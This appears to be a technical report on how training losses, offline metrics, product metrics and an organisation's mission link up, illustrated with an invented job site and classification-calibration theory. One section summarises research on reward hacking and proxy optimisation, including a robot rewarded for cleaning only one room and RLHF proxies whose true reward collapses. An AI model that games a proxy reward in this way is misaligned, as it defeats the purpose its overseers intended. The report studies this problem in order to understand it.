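# Layered objectives in machine learning practice: from training loss to product metric to mission

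## The four objectives and the links between them

People judge a machine learning model in use by four layered objectives. Engineers train it by minimising a training loss, compare it with rival models on a validation metric, and release it if a product metric improves among real users. The fourth objective is the mission, the purpose of the organisation behind the model, which none of these figures captures. Each objective is linked to the next one up by the assumption that improving the lower one improves the upper one.

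An invented job site will serve as the example. It shows every visitor a ranked list of vacancies, and its objectives are these:

- Training loss: the team trains the ranking model with logistic loss (explained below) to predict whether a user will apply to a vacancy.
- Validation metric: the team picks between models by a ranking score. Take a vacancy that a user applied to and one that the same user ignored; the score is the share of such pairs in which the model puts the applied-for vacancy higher. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.
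- Product metric: the team launches a new model if applications per visitor rise.
- Mission: the site exists to help people find work they keep.

Practitioners noticed this layering early. The blog post *Optimizing things* (2014) describes a film recommender whose new version has a lower squared error but worse results with users. The obvious remedy is to test on users directly, but then someone must choose what to count, and optimising that count too hard may also do harm. The textbook chapter *Setting and Measuring Goals* divides the layers differently, into the goals of the organisation, the product, the users and the model, which is a useful reminder that users have their own aims. Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's best practices, reserves the word "objective" for the number an algorithm optimises. This report uses the word for all four layers, including the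 mission, which no algorithm optimises.

### Why the layers exist

Each objective below the mission exists because the one above it can't be used at that stage of the work. If the mission could be used at every stage, it would be simpler to train on it alone.

Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, guided by the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter moves. In classification, the error one cares about is the 0–1 loss, which is one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one. It rarely changes when a parameter moves slightly, so it gives the optimiser almost no guidance. Suppose a user applied to a vacancy, and an adjustment raises the probability the model gave to that event from 0.1 to 0.2. With a cut-off at 0.5, both answers are wrong and the 0–1 loss stays at one. Logistic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to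 what happened, falls from 2.30 to 1.61, reflecting the improvement. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, also note that minimising the average 0–1 loss directly is computationally intractable for many classes of functions. Practitioners therefore minimise a surrogate loss, an easily minimised function that replaces the error they care about.

Choosing between trained models calls for speed. A team can train far more models than it can try on visitors, and *Production Ranking Systems* (2019) gives exactly this reason for offline scores: capacity for live tests is limited, so a model must first show a significant gain on stored data. *AutoLR* (2026), which describes a system that automates research on industrial recommenders, has a current version of the arrangement. The system gives each candidate change to the code a single score,

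$$s = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\phi(\mathbf{m}),$$

where $\mathbf{m}$ lists offline metrics for clicks and watch time, $\phi$ puts them on a common scale, and engineers fix the weights $\mathbf{w}$ beforehand. A candidate must also keep every metric on a protected list from falling by more than a set margin. Live tests then judge other things, such as total consumption time.

Stored data are not enough to decide whether to launch a new ranking, because they record how users behaved under the old one. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) distinguishes offline testing on historical data from online testing after deployment, when the team can observe how users respond.

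Mission outcomes are slow to appear, and few are observed. In a field experiment on a job recommender, *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) compared five algorithms on 18,947 job seekers. Under the algorithm with the lowest rates, users clicked on 4.2% of recommended vacancies and applied to 0.45%. Across the whole experiment, the researchers observed three hires from the recommendations, too few to rank the algorithms by hires, let alone by whether the jobs lasted. Lecture notes by Kaestner give a schedule for a shopping recommender that reflects this difference in speed, with model properties monitored continuously, user outcomes reviewed weekly, leading indicators monthly and organisational objectives quarterly.

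The mission also has no agreed measure. The team would have to decide whether a job counts as kept after three months or a year, and whether the site gets credit for someone who would have found the same job anyway. Zinkevich observes that members of a team often cannot agree on the true objective, and that often there isn't one. Even the product metric can change during a project. An engineer interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) recalled an experiment that was producing large gains on the company's chosen metric. Midway through, the company's priorities shifted, the key metrics changed with them, and the team ended the experiment.

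### Risk, held-out data and A/B tests

A loss measures the error on one example, and risk is the expected loss over the whole population. For the job site, that population is every pair of user and vacancy it might have to judge, logged or not. If a rule that predicts whether a user will apply is wrong for 12 pairs in every 100, its risk under the 0–1 loss is 0.12. No model could reduce the risk to zero, since two users with identical records may act differently. If the best possible rule is wrong for 10 pairs in 100, the first rule's excess risk, which is its risk minus the lowest possible risk, is 0.02.

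Teams don't have data on the whole population, so they estimate risk on held-out data, which are examples not used in training. With 100,000 logged pairs, the job site might train on 80,000 and hold out 20,000. Zinkevich recommends splitting by date, such as training on data through January 5th and testing on data from January 6th onward, because that is closer to the data the model will receive in production.

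An A/B test randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results. Suppose 10,000 visitors see the current ranking and make 800 applications, while another 10,000 see the new one and make 860. The treatment effect is the change the new version causes, estimated here as 0.6 more applications per 100 visitors. The estimate is causal because random assignment means that, apart from the ranking, the two groups differ only by chance. But with samples of this size, if applications are independent events, chance alone would typically make the groups differ by about 0.4 applications per 100 visitors in either direction, even if the new ranking had no effect.

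### What a sound link requires

*Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a checklist for industry, sets the basic requirement that a gain in the offline metric should also appear in the business metric, but it doesn't specify which gains. The answer can take three forms, which differ considerably in what they guarantee.

The weakest kind of link, in practical terms, is that the same model is best on both the lower and the upper objective. Theorists have this link in mind when they ask whether a surrogate loss is a legitimate substitute for the 0–1 loss. It applies only to the best model, so short of that point, improving the lower objective may not improve the upper one.

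A much stronger property is that improvements coincide. Here, whenever one model beats another on the lower objective, it does at least as well on the upper one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this a formal definition in reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and a reward function scores the results. Write $J_1$ and $J_2$ for the expected scores of a policy under two reward functions. The pair is "hackable" if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

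$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

and unhackable otherwise. A single disagreement is enough to fail.

The cleaning robot example from Skalse and colleagues shows how easily that happens. Three rooms are equally worth cleaning, but the designer rewards the robot only for the attic. Cleaning just the attic then earns more reward than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner would rather have two clean rooms. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom removes the problem in this case, but unhackability is a strict condition in general. If the robot can choose from all policies, including those that act partly at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. For any finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that some less trivial unhackable pair exists. A team choosing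 among a dozen trained models is in the finite case, so improving one of its metrics might never worsen another, but this isn't guaranteed for the metrics it uses.

Most working teams settle for a weaker link, in which higher scores on one objective tend to go with higher scores on the objective above it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use this idea to define a correlated proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under some existing "base" policy. In their traffic control example, average vehicle speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as people drive in the usual way.

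Four invented models for the job site show that one of these properties can hold without another. In this example, the team can build only these models, and the application rates are the true rates rather than noisy estimates.

| Model | Ranking score on held-out data | Applications per 100 visitors |
|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 0.70 | 8.0 |
| B | 0.74 | 7.6 |
| C | 0.78 | 7.3 |
| D | 0.82 | 8.6 |

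Model D is best in both columns, so the best values coincide, but improvements do not always coincide. Moving from A to B, from B to C or from A to C raises the ranking score but reduces applications, so the two measures move in opposite directions for three of the six possible pairs. The correlation across the four models is still positive, about 0.34, so improvements coincide on average.

This helps the team if it reaches D. If it runs out of time or data at C, it will have raised the score but ended up with the worst product of the four. Among A, B and C, the correlation between score and product quality is close to −1. An average describes only the models included in it, and a team searching for better models is deliberately moving outside that group.

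If improvements on the two objectives coincide for every pair of models, then the sole best model on the lower objective is also best, or tied for best, on the upper one, and the correlation between the objectives cannot be negative. But neither of these two properties guarantees that if the next launch improves the lower objective, it will also improve the upper one.

### Silent breaks

The slide from A to C is a silent break, meaning that a link fails while the lower objective keeps improving. If the lower objective stalled, someone would investigate, but here the ranking score gives no one a reason to.

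Zinkevich gives an example one layer higher. An engineer adds a feature that lowers the logistic loss of predicting app installs, and the install rate also rises in a live experiment. But at the launch review, someone points out that daily active users have dropped by 5%, so the team does not launch.

Laidlaw and colleagues studied four realistic reinforcement learning environments: traffic control, pandemic mitigation, blood glucose regulation and the training of language models on human feedback. In all four, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy without restraint broke the correlation and left the true reward lower than before. Skalse and colleagues report that in earlier experiments both rewards typically rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. An optimiser in these environments searches much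 harder than a product team choosing between a few models, so the frequency of failure does not apply to product teams, but the mechanism does, and it matters more as teams automate the search for models.

### What can support each link

Support for the training loss can come from a proof. Bartlett and colleagues show that, if the surrogate loss meets a condition called classification calibration, driving the surrogate risk towards its lowest possible value also drives the 0–1 risk towards its own lowest value, for any data distribution. This doesn't imply that each drop in logistic loss reduces the number of mistakes. The job site's validation metric also needs a separate argument, because it is a ranking score.

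No theorem covers the step from validation metric to product metric, because it depends on how people respond when the list they see changes. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026), on software agents that generate and tune models at LinkedIn, names a possible gap between offline and online metrics as a central limitation, and it evaluates only offline quality. Evidence about the link between the two has to come from experiments. A single A/B test compares only two models, so many such comparisons are needed. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) therefore proposes serving several settings of one model to random groups of users and then regressing the live results on the offline scores.

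Experiments can also connect a quick product metric to a slower one, if someone can define the slower one. The job site's mission is hard to define this way. More applications might mean more people in lasting work, or more people applying for jobs they will not get. LinkedIn seems to recognise the second possibility, since *LinkSAGE* (2024) counts "qualified applications", those from people whom the employer targeted or who match the job's attributes, separately from the total. This makes the count more informative, but it still doesn't measure lasting jobs. The site could ask some of the people it helped whether they are still employed, though their answers would be only partial evidence. People would still have to argue about what the metric leaves out, and Zinkevich, who otherwise favours measuring everything, leaves the connection between metric and mission to human judgement.

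## Choosing a training loss that leads to correct decisions

The first link in the chain is between the training loss and the number of wrong decisions. Suppose the job site wants to remind users about vacancies they have saved, but only when a user is more likely than not to apply. For each case $x$, the label $y$ is $+1$ if the user applies and $-1$ if not. The model gives $x$ a real-valued score $f(x)$, and the site sends a reminder if the score is positive. A decision is wrong if the score and $y$ have opposite signs.

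The team needs to know whether a model with a very low surrogate loss also makes few mistakes. Bartlett and colleagues settled most of this question for two classes, building on earlier work. *A Note on Margin-based Loss Functions in Classification* (Lin, 2001) showed that under a wide range of losses the ideal score for each case has the right sign. *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* (Zhang, 2004) bounded the extra errors that can remain when a model falls short of the ideal. *Consistency of Support Vector Machines and Other Regularized Kernel Classifiers* (Steinwart, 2005) proved that several versions of the support vector machine, a popular classifier, approach the lowest possible error rate on any task as the amount of data grows. Bartlett and colleagues added the weakest condition on the loss that makes such a guarantee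 possible, and the tightest bound that holds for every population.

### Why the 0–1 loss is hard to minimise

The 0–1 loss gives gradient methods very little guidance, and minimising it without gradients is also hard. The average loss jumps up or down whenever a change in the parameters moves a training case across the cut-off, and a setting that is better than all nearby ones may still be far from the best overall. Zhang describes the problem as typically NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that reliably solves large instances in a reasonable time.

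A convex loss avoids this. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so any point that is lowest in its neighbourhood is also lowest overall. If the score is linear in the model's parameters, a convex loss makes the average training loss convex in those parameters.

Neural networks do not have this advantage, because their scores are not linear in their parameters. Networks used for classification usually train on logistic loss anyway. In 2006 Bartlett and colleagues wrote that convex methods had largely displaced neural networks, which is no longer true. The theory still applies to neural networks, because it concerns what a low loss implies, regardless of how the optimiser reached it.

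### Margins and conditional risk

The losses in this theory depend on the score only through the margin, $y f(x)$, which is positive when the decision is right. A score of 2 gives a margin of 2 if the user applies and −2 if the user does not. Four common choices, written as functions $\varphi$ of the margin $\alpha$, are:

- Hinge loss, $\max(1-\alpha, 0)$, which support vector machines use.
- Truncated quadratic loss, $\max(1-\alpha, 0)^2$.
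- Exponential loss, $e^{-\alpha}$, which the boosting method AdaBoost uses.
- Logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-\alpha})$. This is the negative log probability from the previous section, if the model turns a score into a probability by the formula $1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$.

| Margin | −5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Truncated quadratic | 36 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
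| Exponential | 148 | 2.72 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Logistic | 5.01 | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

The hinge, truncated quadratic and exponential losses are upper bounds on the 0–1 loss, as is the logistic loss divided by $\ln 2$. Lin rightly points out that minimising an upper bound is quite different from minimising the original function, especially when the bound is loose, although people often justify surrogates by arguing that lowering the bound limits the error. Bartlett and colleagues prove that every suitable loss is an upper bound on the 0–1 loss after rescaling, but an upper bound need not be a suitable loss, and the kinked loss described below is one that fails badly.

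A better analysis takes one kind of case at a time. Consider all the cases with the same description $x$, and let $\eta$ be the share in which the user applies. The model has to give them all the same score, so let $\alpha$ now stand for that score. The margin is $\alpha$ when the user applies and $-\alpha$ otherwise, which makes the expected surrogate loss

$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\varphi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\varphi(-\alpha).$$

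This is the conditional risk, and its average over the population is the surrogate risk $R_\varphi(f)$. A model that can assign any score to any $x$ can minimise the conditional risk separately for each kind of case. Whether the loss leads to correct decisions therefore depends on which score minimises $C_\eta$.

If 30% of users in a given kind of case apply, the conditional risk under hinge loss is $0.3(1-\alpha) + 0.7(1+\alpha) = 1 + 0.4\alpha$ for scores between −1 and 1. The risk is lowest, at 0.6, when the score is −1, and it rises again as the score falls below −1. The ideal score is therefore negative, and the site correctly sends no reminder.

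### Classification calibration

Write $H(\eta)$ for the lowest value that the conditional risk can take at any score. Write $H^-(\eta)$ for the lowest value it can take if the score must be zero or on the wrong side, meaning negative when $\eta$ is above one half and positive when $\eta$ is below it. In the hinge example $H(0.3)$ is 0.6 and $H^-(0.3)$ is 1. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if

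$$H^-(\eta) > H(\eta) \quad\text{for every } \eta \neq \tfrac12 .$$

With a classification-calibrated loss, a score on the wrong side always adds expected loss, however close the case is to 50:50. The term can be confusing because people also call a model calibrated when its probability forecasts are accurate, so that users apply in 70% of the cases to which it gives a 70% chance. Hinge loss is classification-calibrated but doesn't yield usable probabilities.

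Lin's earlier result explains why so many losses have ideal scores with the right sign. He assumes that $\varphi(z) < \varphi(-z)$ for every positive $z$, so that a right answer always has a smaller loss than an equally strong wrong one, and that $\varphi$ has a non-zero slope at zero. If $\eta$ is above one half, a negative score cannot be ideal, because flipping its sign puts the smaller loss on the more common outcome and so lowers the conditional risk. A score of zero cannot be ideal either, because the slope of the conditional risk there is $(2\eta-1)\varphi'(0)$, which is not zero, so a small move in one direction lowers the risk.

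Lin also shows that this result can hold even when the loss rises again for large positive margins. The squared loss $(1-\alpha)^2$, for example, is 4 at a margin of 3 and also at −1. It therefore penalizes a very confident right answer as much as a wrong one, but its ideal score still has the right sign.

### How a low surrogate risk limits errors

Real models don't reach the ideal score, so the team also needs to know how many extra errors a near miss allows. Let $R(f)$ be the risk under the 0–1 loss, $R^*$ its lowest possible value, and $R^*_\varphi$ the lowest possible surrogate risk. Bartlett and colleagues prove that for every score function $f$ and every population,

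$$\psi\big(R(f)-R^*\big) \le R_\varphi(f)-R^*_\varphi ,$$

where the function $\psi$ depends only on the loss. The quantity $R(f)-R^*$ is the excess risk, and a value of 0.05 amounts to five points of excess error.

To construct $\psi$, take a kind of case with $\eta$ above one half and set $\theta = 2\eta - 1$. The right decision is wrong in a share $1-\eta$ of such cases and the opposite decision in a share $\eta$, so $\theta$ is the excess error from deciding wrongly. With $\eta = 0.7$, the error rates are 30% and 70%, and $\theta$ is 0.4. The least extra surrogate loss that a wrong-side score can incur is

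$$\tilde\psi(\theta) = H^-\!\left(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\right) - H\!\left(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\right).$$

The ψ-transform, $\psi$, is the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds $\tilde\psi$. The proof then runs as follows:

1. The excess risk is an average over the population in which each wrong-side case counts $|2\eta(x)-1|$ and every other case counts zero.
2. For a convex function, the value at an average is never more than the average of the values (Jensen's inequality). Also, $\psi(0)=0$. So $\psi$ of the excess risk is at most the average in which each wrong-side case counts $\psi(|2\eta(x)-1|)$ and every other case counts zero.
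3. By construction, $\psi(|2\eta(x)-1|)$ is at most $H^-(\eta(x)) - H(\eta(x))$. A wrong-side score has a conditional risk of at least $H^-(\eta(x))$. Each wrong-side case therefore counts no more than the amount by which its conditional risk exceeds the minimum.
4. Right-side cases also have conditional risks at or above the minimum. Including them can only raise the total, which is then the excess surrogate risk.

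No better bound is possible without further information about the population. For any $\theta$ between 0 and 1, Bartlett and colleagues construct a population with just two kinds of case in which the excess error is $\theta$ and the excess surrogate risk is as close to $\psi(\theta)$ as one likes. They also show that if a loss is not calibrated, there is a population on which the surrogate risk can approach its minimum while the excess error stays above some fixed amount.

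The minimum $R^*_\varphi$ is taken over all possible score functions. The next section covers the further checks needed when a model can represent only some of these functions, or when a problem has more than two classes.

### A test for convex losses

The derivative of a convex loss at zero determines whether the loss is classification-calibrated. Bartlett and colleagues prove that it is calibrated exactly when this derivative exists and is negative.

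The slope of $C_\eta$ at a score of zero shows why this is sufficient. It equals $(2\eta-1)\varphi'(0)$, which is negative when $\eta$ is above one half and $\varphi'(0)$ is below zero. Some positive score is therefore better than zero. Since $C_\eta$ is itself convex, no negative score can be better than zero, and the best that a wrong-side score can achieve is $\varphi(0)$. This also simplifies the ψ-transform to

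$$\psi(\theta) = \varphi(0) - H\!\left(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\right).$$

All four losses in the table pass the test. Hinge loss has a kink, but it is at a margin of 1, where it does not affect the result. The test does not apply to nonconvex losses, but some of them are also calibrated. An example is the sigmoid loss, $1-\tanh(k\alpha)$ for a positive constant $k$, although its conditional risk has no minimum and keeps falling as the score goes to infinity in the correct direction.

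A kink at zero is a different matter. Imagine that an engineer at the job site starts from $e^{-\alpha}$ and decides that wrong answers should cost more. The engineer doubles the exponent for margins at or below zero:

$$\varphi(\alpha) = \begin{cases} e^{-2\alpha} & \text{if } \alpha \le 0,\\ e^{-\alpha} & \text{if } \alpha > 0.\end{cases}$$

This loss is Bartlett and colleagues' counterexample. It is convex, decreasing and everywhere above the 0–1 loss, and it looks like a sensible change. But its slope at zero is −2 on the left and −1 on the right.

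Consider raising the score slightly above zero. The loss on users who apply falls at rate 1, and the loss on users who don't apply rises at rate 2. The conditional risk therefore changes at the rate

$$-\eta + 2(1-\eta) = 2 - 3\eta ,$$

which is positive whenever $\eta$ is below 2/3. Lowering the score below zero changes the risk at the rate $3\eta - 1$, which is positive whenever $\eta$ is above 1/3. For every $\eta$ between 1/3 and 2/3, both moves make things worse, and the ideal score is exactly zero.

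The model thus gives a score of zero both to a vacancy with a 40% chance of an application and to one with a 60% chance. Since the site sends reminders only for positive scores, it sends none for either. If every vacancy had a 60% chance, the model would be wrong 60% of the time when 40% was achievable. This excess error of 20 percentage points occurs even though the surrogate risk is as low as possible, and it approaches 33 points as the probability approaches 2/3. Sending reminders at a score of zero as well would only move the mistakes to vacancies with a chance below 50%.

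This is a silent break, because the training loss can reach its minimum without revealing the problem. More data would not help. The problem is also not visible in clear-cut cases, since at $\eta = 0.8$ the ideal score is about 0.23, which has the right sign.

### What the bound is worth in numbers

For the other three losses, the simplified formula gives $\psi$ in a few lines. We find the best score, compute $H(\eta)$, and substitute $\eta = (1+\theta)/2$ with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. All three losses have $\varphi(0)=1$.

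**Hinge.** The conditional risk is linear in the score between −1 and 1, so the best score is the endpoint that matches the more common outcome. This gives $H(\eta) = 2\min(\eta, 1-\eta)$, which becomes $1-\theta$. Hence $\psi(\theta) = \theta$, or $|\theta|$ if $\theta$ can be negative.

**Truncated quadratic.** For $\alpha$ between −1 and 1, the conditional risk is $\eta(1-\alpha)^2 + (1-\eta)(1+\alpha)^2$. Its derivative is zero at $\alpha = 2\eta-1$, where the risk is $4\eta(1-\eta) = 1-\theta^2$. Hence $\psi(\theta) = \theta^2$.

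For the exponential loss, setting the derivative of $\eta e^{-\alpha} + (1-\eta)e^{\alpha}$ to zero gives $\alpha = \tfrac12\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. The risk at this $\alpha$ is $2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)} = \sqrt{1-\theta^2}$, so $\psi(\theta) = 1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$.

Suppose a model's surrogate risk is 0.02 above the minimum. Its excess error is then at most 0.02 (2 percentage points) with hinge loss, $\sqrt{0.02}$ (about 14 points) with truncated quadratic loss, and $\sqrt{1-0.98^2}$ (about 20 points) with exponential loss. Halving either of the last two bounds requires cutting the excess surrogate risk roughly fourfold.

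An excess risk of 0.02 is a different amount on each loss's scale, so these figures do not rank hinge loss above the others. Suppose every case has a 60% chance of an application and a model scores them all at zero, so the site sends no reminders and makes 20 points of excess error. The model's excess risk is 0.2 in hinge loss, 0.04 in truncated quadratic loss and about 0.02 in exponential loss, and all three bounds recover the 20 points exactly. The scale of any single loss is also arbitrary. Multiplying hinge loss by 0.1 leaves its ideal scores unchanged, but an excess risk of 0.02 would then permit 20 points of excess error instead of 2.

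For logistic loss, $\psi(\theta)$ is $\ln 2$ minus the entropy $-\eta\ln\eta-(1-\eta)\ln(1-\eta)$ at $\eta=(1+\theta)/2$. It is close to $\theta^2/2$ for small $\theta$, so an excess of 0.02 again permits about 20 points. A table in *Large margin classifiers*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe's shorter conference version of the theory, gives the transform as $\theta$ instead. That cannot be right, because it would make $\psi(1)$ equal 1, and $\psi(1)$ must equal $\varphi(0)$, which is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

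Excess error can rise even as the bound on it falls. Suppose that half the saved vacancies have a 90% chance of an application and half have a 60% chance. An early model scores them all at 0.1, so the site sends every reminder. This is the best policy, with an error rate of 25%. Further training moves the scores to 2.2 for the 90% group and −0.1 for the 60% group. The expected logistic loss falls from 0.67 to 0.51, but the site stops reminding the 60% group and the overall error rate rises to 35%. The excess error that the theorem permits falls from about 57 points to 18, while the actual excess error rises from 0 to 10. Decisions can therefore get worse during training even as a calibrated loss falls, though the theorem limits how much worse than the best policy they can be once the surrogate risk is nearly minimal.

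### When few cases are near 50:50

The bound for truncated quadratic or exponential loss is loose because of cases where the two classes are almost equally likely. Scoring such a case on the wrong side of the decision threshold adds very little surrogate loss, so a model with small excess surrogate risk can still make this mistake on many of them. If the population has few such cases, the bound permits less error.

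Suppose no saved vacancy has a chance of application between 30% and 70%. Every wrong-side case then has a $\theta$ of at least 0.4. Each one adds $\theta$ to the excess error and, with truncated quadratic loss, at least $\theta^2 \geq 0.4\,\theta$ to the surrogate risk. The excess error is therefore at most $0.02/0.4 = 0.05$, or 5 points instead of 14. The same reasoning gives about 10 points for exponential loss. The table adds an intermediate population, in which the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

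| Permitted excess error at an excess surrogate risk of 0.02 | Any population | Chances spread evenly | No chances between 30% and 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| Truncated quadratic | 14 points | 8 points | 5 points |
| Exponential | 20 points | 12 points | 10 points |

Bartlett and colleagues make this general with a low-noise condition that they take from Mammen and Tsybakov. It requires that for some constants $c$ and $\beta$, and every $\varepsilon > 0$,

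$$\Pr\!\left(0 < \left|\eta(X)-\tfrac12\right| \le \varepsilon\right) \le c\,\varepsilon^{\beta}.$$

A larger $\beta$ means fewer cases near the boundary. The evenly spread population has $\beta=1$, and a population with a clear gap around one half corresponds to letting $\beta$ go to infinity. Setting $\kappa = \beta/(1+\beta)$ turns this into a scale from 0, which places no restriction on the population, to 1, which requires a gap. The improved bound, with a new constant $c$, is

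$$c\,\big(R(f)-R^*\big)^{\kappa}\;\psi\!\left(\frac{(R(f)-R^*)^{1-\kappa}}{2c}\right) \le R_\varphi(f)-R^*_\varphi .$$

The proof treats cases near the boundary separately. Mistakes there each add little excess error, and the low-noise condition limits how many there can be. Mistakes further away each add substantial surrogate loss, as in the worked example.

For truncated quadratic loss, excess error is at most a constant times the excess surrogate risk raised to the power $1/(2-\kappa)$. The power is 1/2 with no restriction, 2/3 for the evenly spread population and 1 with a gap. The power for hinge loss doesn't improve, because its bound is already proportional to the excess surrogate risk. The team benefits without having to know $\kappa$ or change its training. But it can't observe $\eta$, so it can only estimate how many cases are close to the boundary, and an overconfident model would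 make that estimate too low.

### Choosing between calibrated losses

A team that writes its own loss should test it before training. For a convex loss, checking the slope at zero is enough. For any other loss, the team can compute $C_\eta$ over a grid of scores and check that the score with the lowest value has the right sign. The team should include values of $\eta$ such as 0.45 and 0.55, since the kinked loss would pass a check that covered only clear-cut cases.

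Choosing among the losses that pass involves a trade-off. Bartlett and colleagues show that flatter losses have a more favourable $\psi$, but more sharply curved ones can make better use of data. They simulated a family of losses of the form $-2\alpha + |\alpha|^p$ plus a constant, on samples of 10 to 10,000 cases. A larger $p$ makes the loss flatter near zero. At $p=2$, the permitted error is proportional to the excess surrogate risk to the power 0.5, and at $p=3.5$ to the power 0.71, which is better. But the part of the excess surrogate risk that comes from limited data shrinks like $1/n$ at $p=2$ and only like $1/n^{0.7}$ at $p=3.5$, where $n$ is the number of cases. The simulations matched the $1/n$ rate closely and the $1/n^{0.7}$ rate roughly.

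Multiplying the exponents gives a permitted error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for both losses, so the two effects cancel. If no cases in the population have probabilities close to 50:50, the permitted error is proportional to the excess surrogate risk for both losses, and the more curved loss has the better bound. These results compare only bounds, and they give a team little reason to switch between standard losses.

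A more practical reason is mislabelled data. If a user accidentally applies to an unsuitable vacancy, a good model may have a margin of −5 on that case. The exponential loss is then 148 and the logistic loss about 5, so under exponential loss one accidental application can count as much as dozens of ordinary cases. Zhang proposes a variant of truncated quadratic loss that continues as the straight line $-4\alpha$ below a margin of −1, which reduces the loss on this case from 36 to 20.

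The choice of loss matters most when a later part of the system uses the size of the score as well as its sign. Each loss has a different ideal score, and the team can convert scores back into probabilities for three of the four losses.

| Loss | Ideal score | Probability implied by a score $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 if $\eta > \tfrac12$, −1 if $\eta < \tfrac12$ | None |
| Truncated quadratic | $2\eta-1$ | $(s+1)/2$, limited to between 0 and 1 |
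| Exponential | $\tfrac12\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ | $1/(1+e^{-2s})$ |
| Logistic | $\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ | $1/(1+e^{-s})$ |

Hinge loss is adequate for the reminders, which need only a yes or a no, but it would be a poor choice for ranking vacancies, the site's main task. At application rates like the 0.45% in the job-recommender experiment, almost no vacancy has a 50% chance of an application. Predicting "no" for nearly every vacancy therefore gives the fewest errors, and the ideal hinge score for those vacancies is −1. A model could minimise both the hinge risk and the number of errors without ranking them. With logistic loss, the ideal scores for vacancies with chances of 0.2% and 2% are about −6.2 and −3.9, which puts them in the right order.

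Zhang has reservations about logistic loss because its ideal score grows without limit as the probability approaches 0 or 1. He gives the example of a coin that lands heads 99.9% of the time. One model puts the chance of heads at 100% and another at 10%. Enough tosses will almost certainly produce a tail, and a single tail rules out the first model under logistic loss. The method then selects the second, which is far worse for most purposes. Truncated quadratic loss would select the first.

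This criticism is fair for decisions with a 50% cut-off, but the same sensitivity is useful for ranking rare events. If a vacancy has a 2% chance and the model predicts 0.2%, the excess logistic risk is about 0.028, some 40 times the excess from an error of the same 1.8 percentage points near 50%. With truncated quadratic loss, the excess is 0.0013 in both cases. Predicting 0.2% instead of 2% would place a good vacancy far down the list, so the job site has reason to keep logistic loss for its ranking model.

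Probabilities also make it easier to change the decision rule. If the site later decides that a missed application is worse than an unwanted reminder, it might send reminders whenever the chance exceeds 20%. With a logistic model whose probabilities are accurate, the team only has to move the cut-off to a score of about −1.4. With hinge scores, the team would have to retrain the model, because the ideal score is the same for a 10% chance as for a 40% chance.

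## Checking the loss for a limited model and limited data

A calibrated loss leads to correct decisions once the surrogate risk is as low as any function could make it. Reaching that minimum would take a model that can give any score to any case, and enough data to know the risk over the whole population. No team has either, because a model can represent only the functions in its hypothesis class, such as straight lines, and the training loss is an average over a sample.

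Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions*, keep these two shortfalls apart. Write $\mathcal H$ for the hypothesis class and $R^*_{\varphi,\mathcal H}$ for the lowest surrogate risk that any model in it can reach. Then

$$R_\varphi(f)-R_\varphi^* = \underbrace{R_\varphi(f)-R^*_{\varphi,\mathcal H}}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{R^*_{\varphi,\mathcal H}-R^*_\varphi}_{\text{approximation error}} .$$

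More data reduces the estimation error but not the approximation error, which depends only on the class. A larger class reduces the approximation error but usually makes its best member harder to find from the same sample. The ψ-transform converts the sum of these two errors into a limit on excess error, and that limit is looser when either one is large.

### A model with one parameter

For the job site's reminders, suppose the only feature $x$ is the number of days since the user saved the vacancy. In 90% of cases, $x=1$ and the user applies. In the other 10%, $x=10$ and the user doesn't. The model is $f(x)=wx$, with a single weight $w$.

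With any positive $w$, every score is positive, so the site sends every reminder and is wrong 10% of the time. But the hinge risk is

$$0.9\max(1-w,0)+0.1\max(1+10w,0),$$

which equals $1+0.1w$ for $w$ between −0.1 and 1. It keeps falling as $w$ drops through zero, and reaches its minimum of 0.99 at $w=-0.1$. Both scores are then negative, the site sends no reminders, and it is wrong 90% of the time.

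| Weight $w$ | Hinge risk | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 10% |
| −0.05 | 0.995 | 90% |
| −0.1 | 0.99 | 90% |

Switching to another loss from the previous section would not help. For a differentiable loss, raising $w$ from zero changes the risk at the rate $\varphi'(0)(0.9\times1-0.1\times10) = -0.1\,\varphi'(0)$. This rate is positive for every convex calibrated loss, so the minimum lies at a negative weight. The ten-day cases are a tenth of the population, but their scores change ten times as fast with $w$ as the other cases' scores, which is just enough to outweigh the majority.

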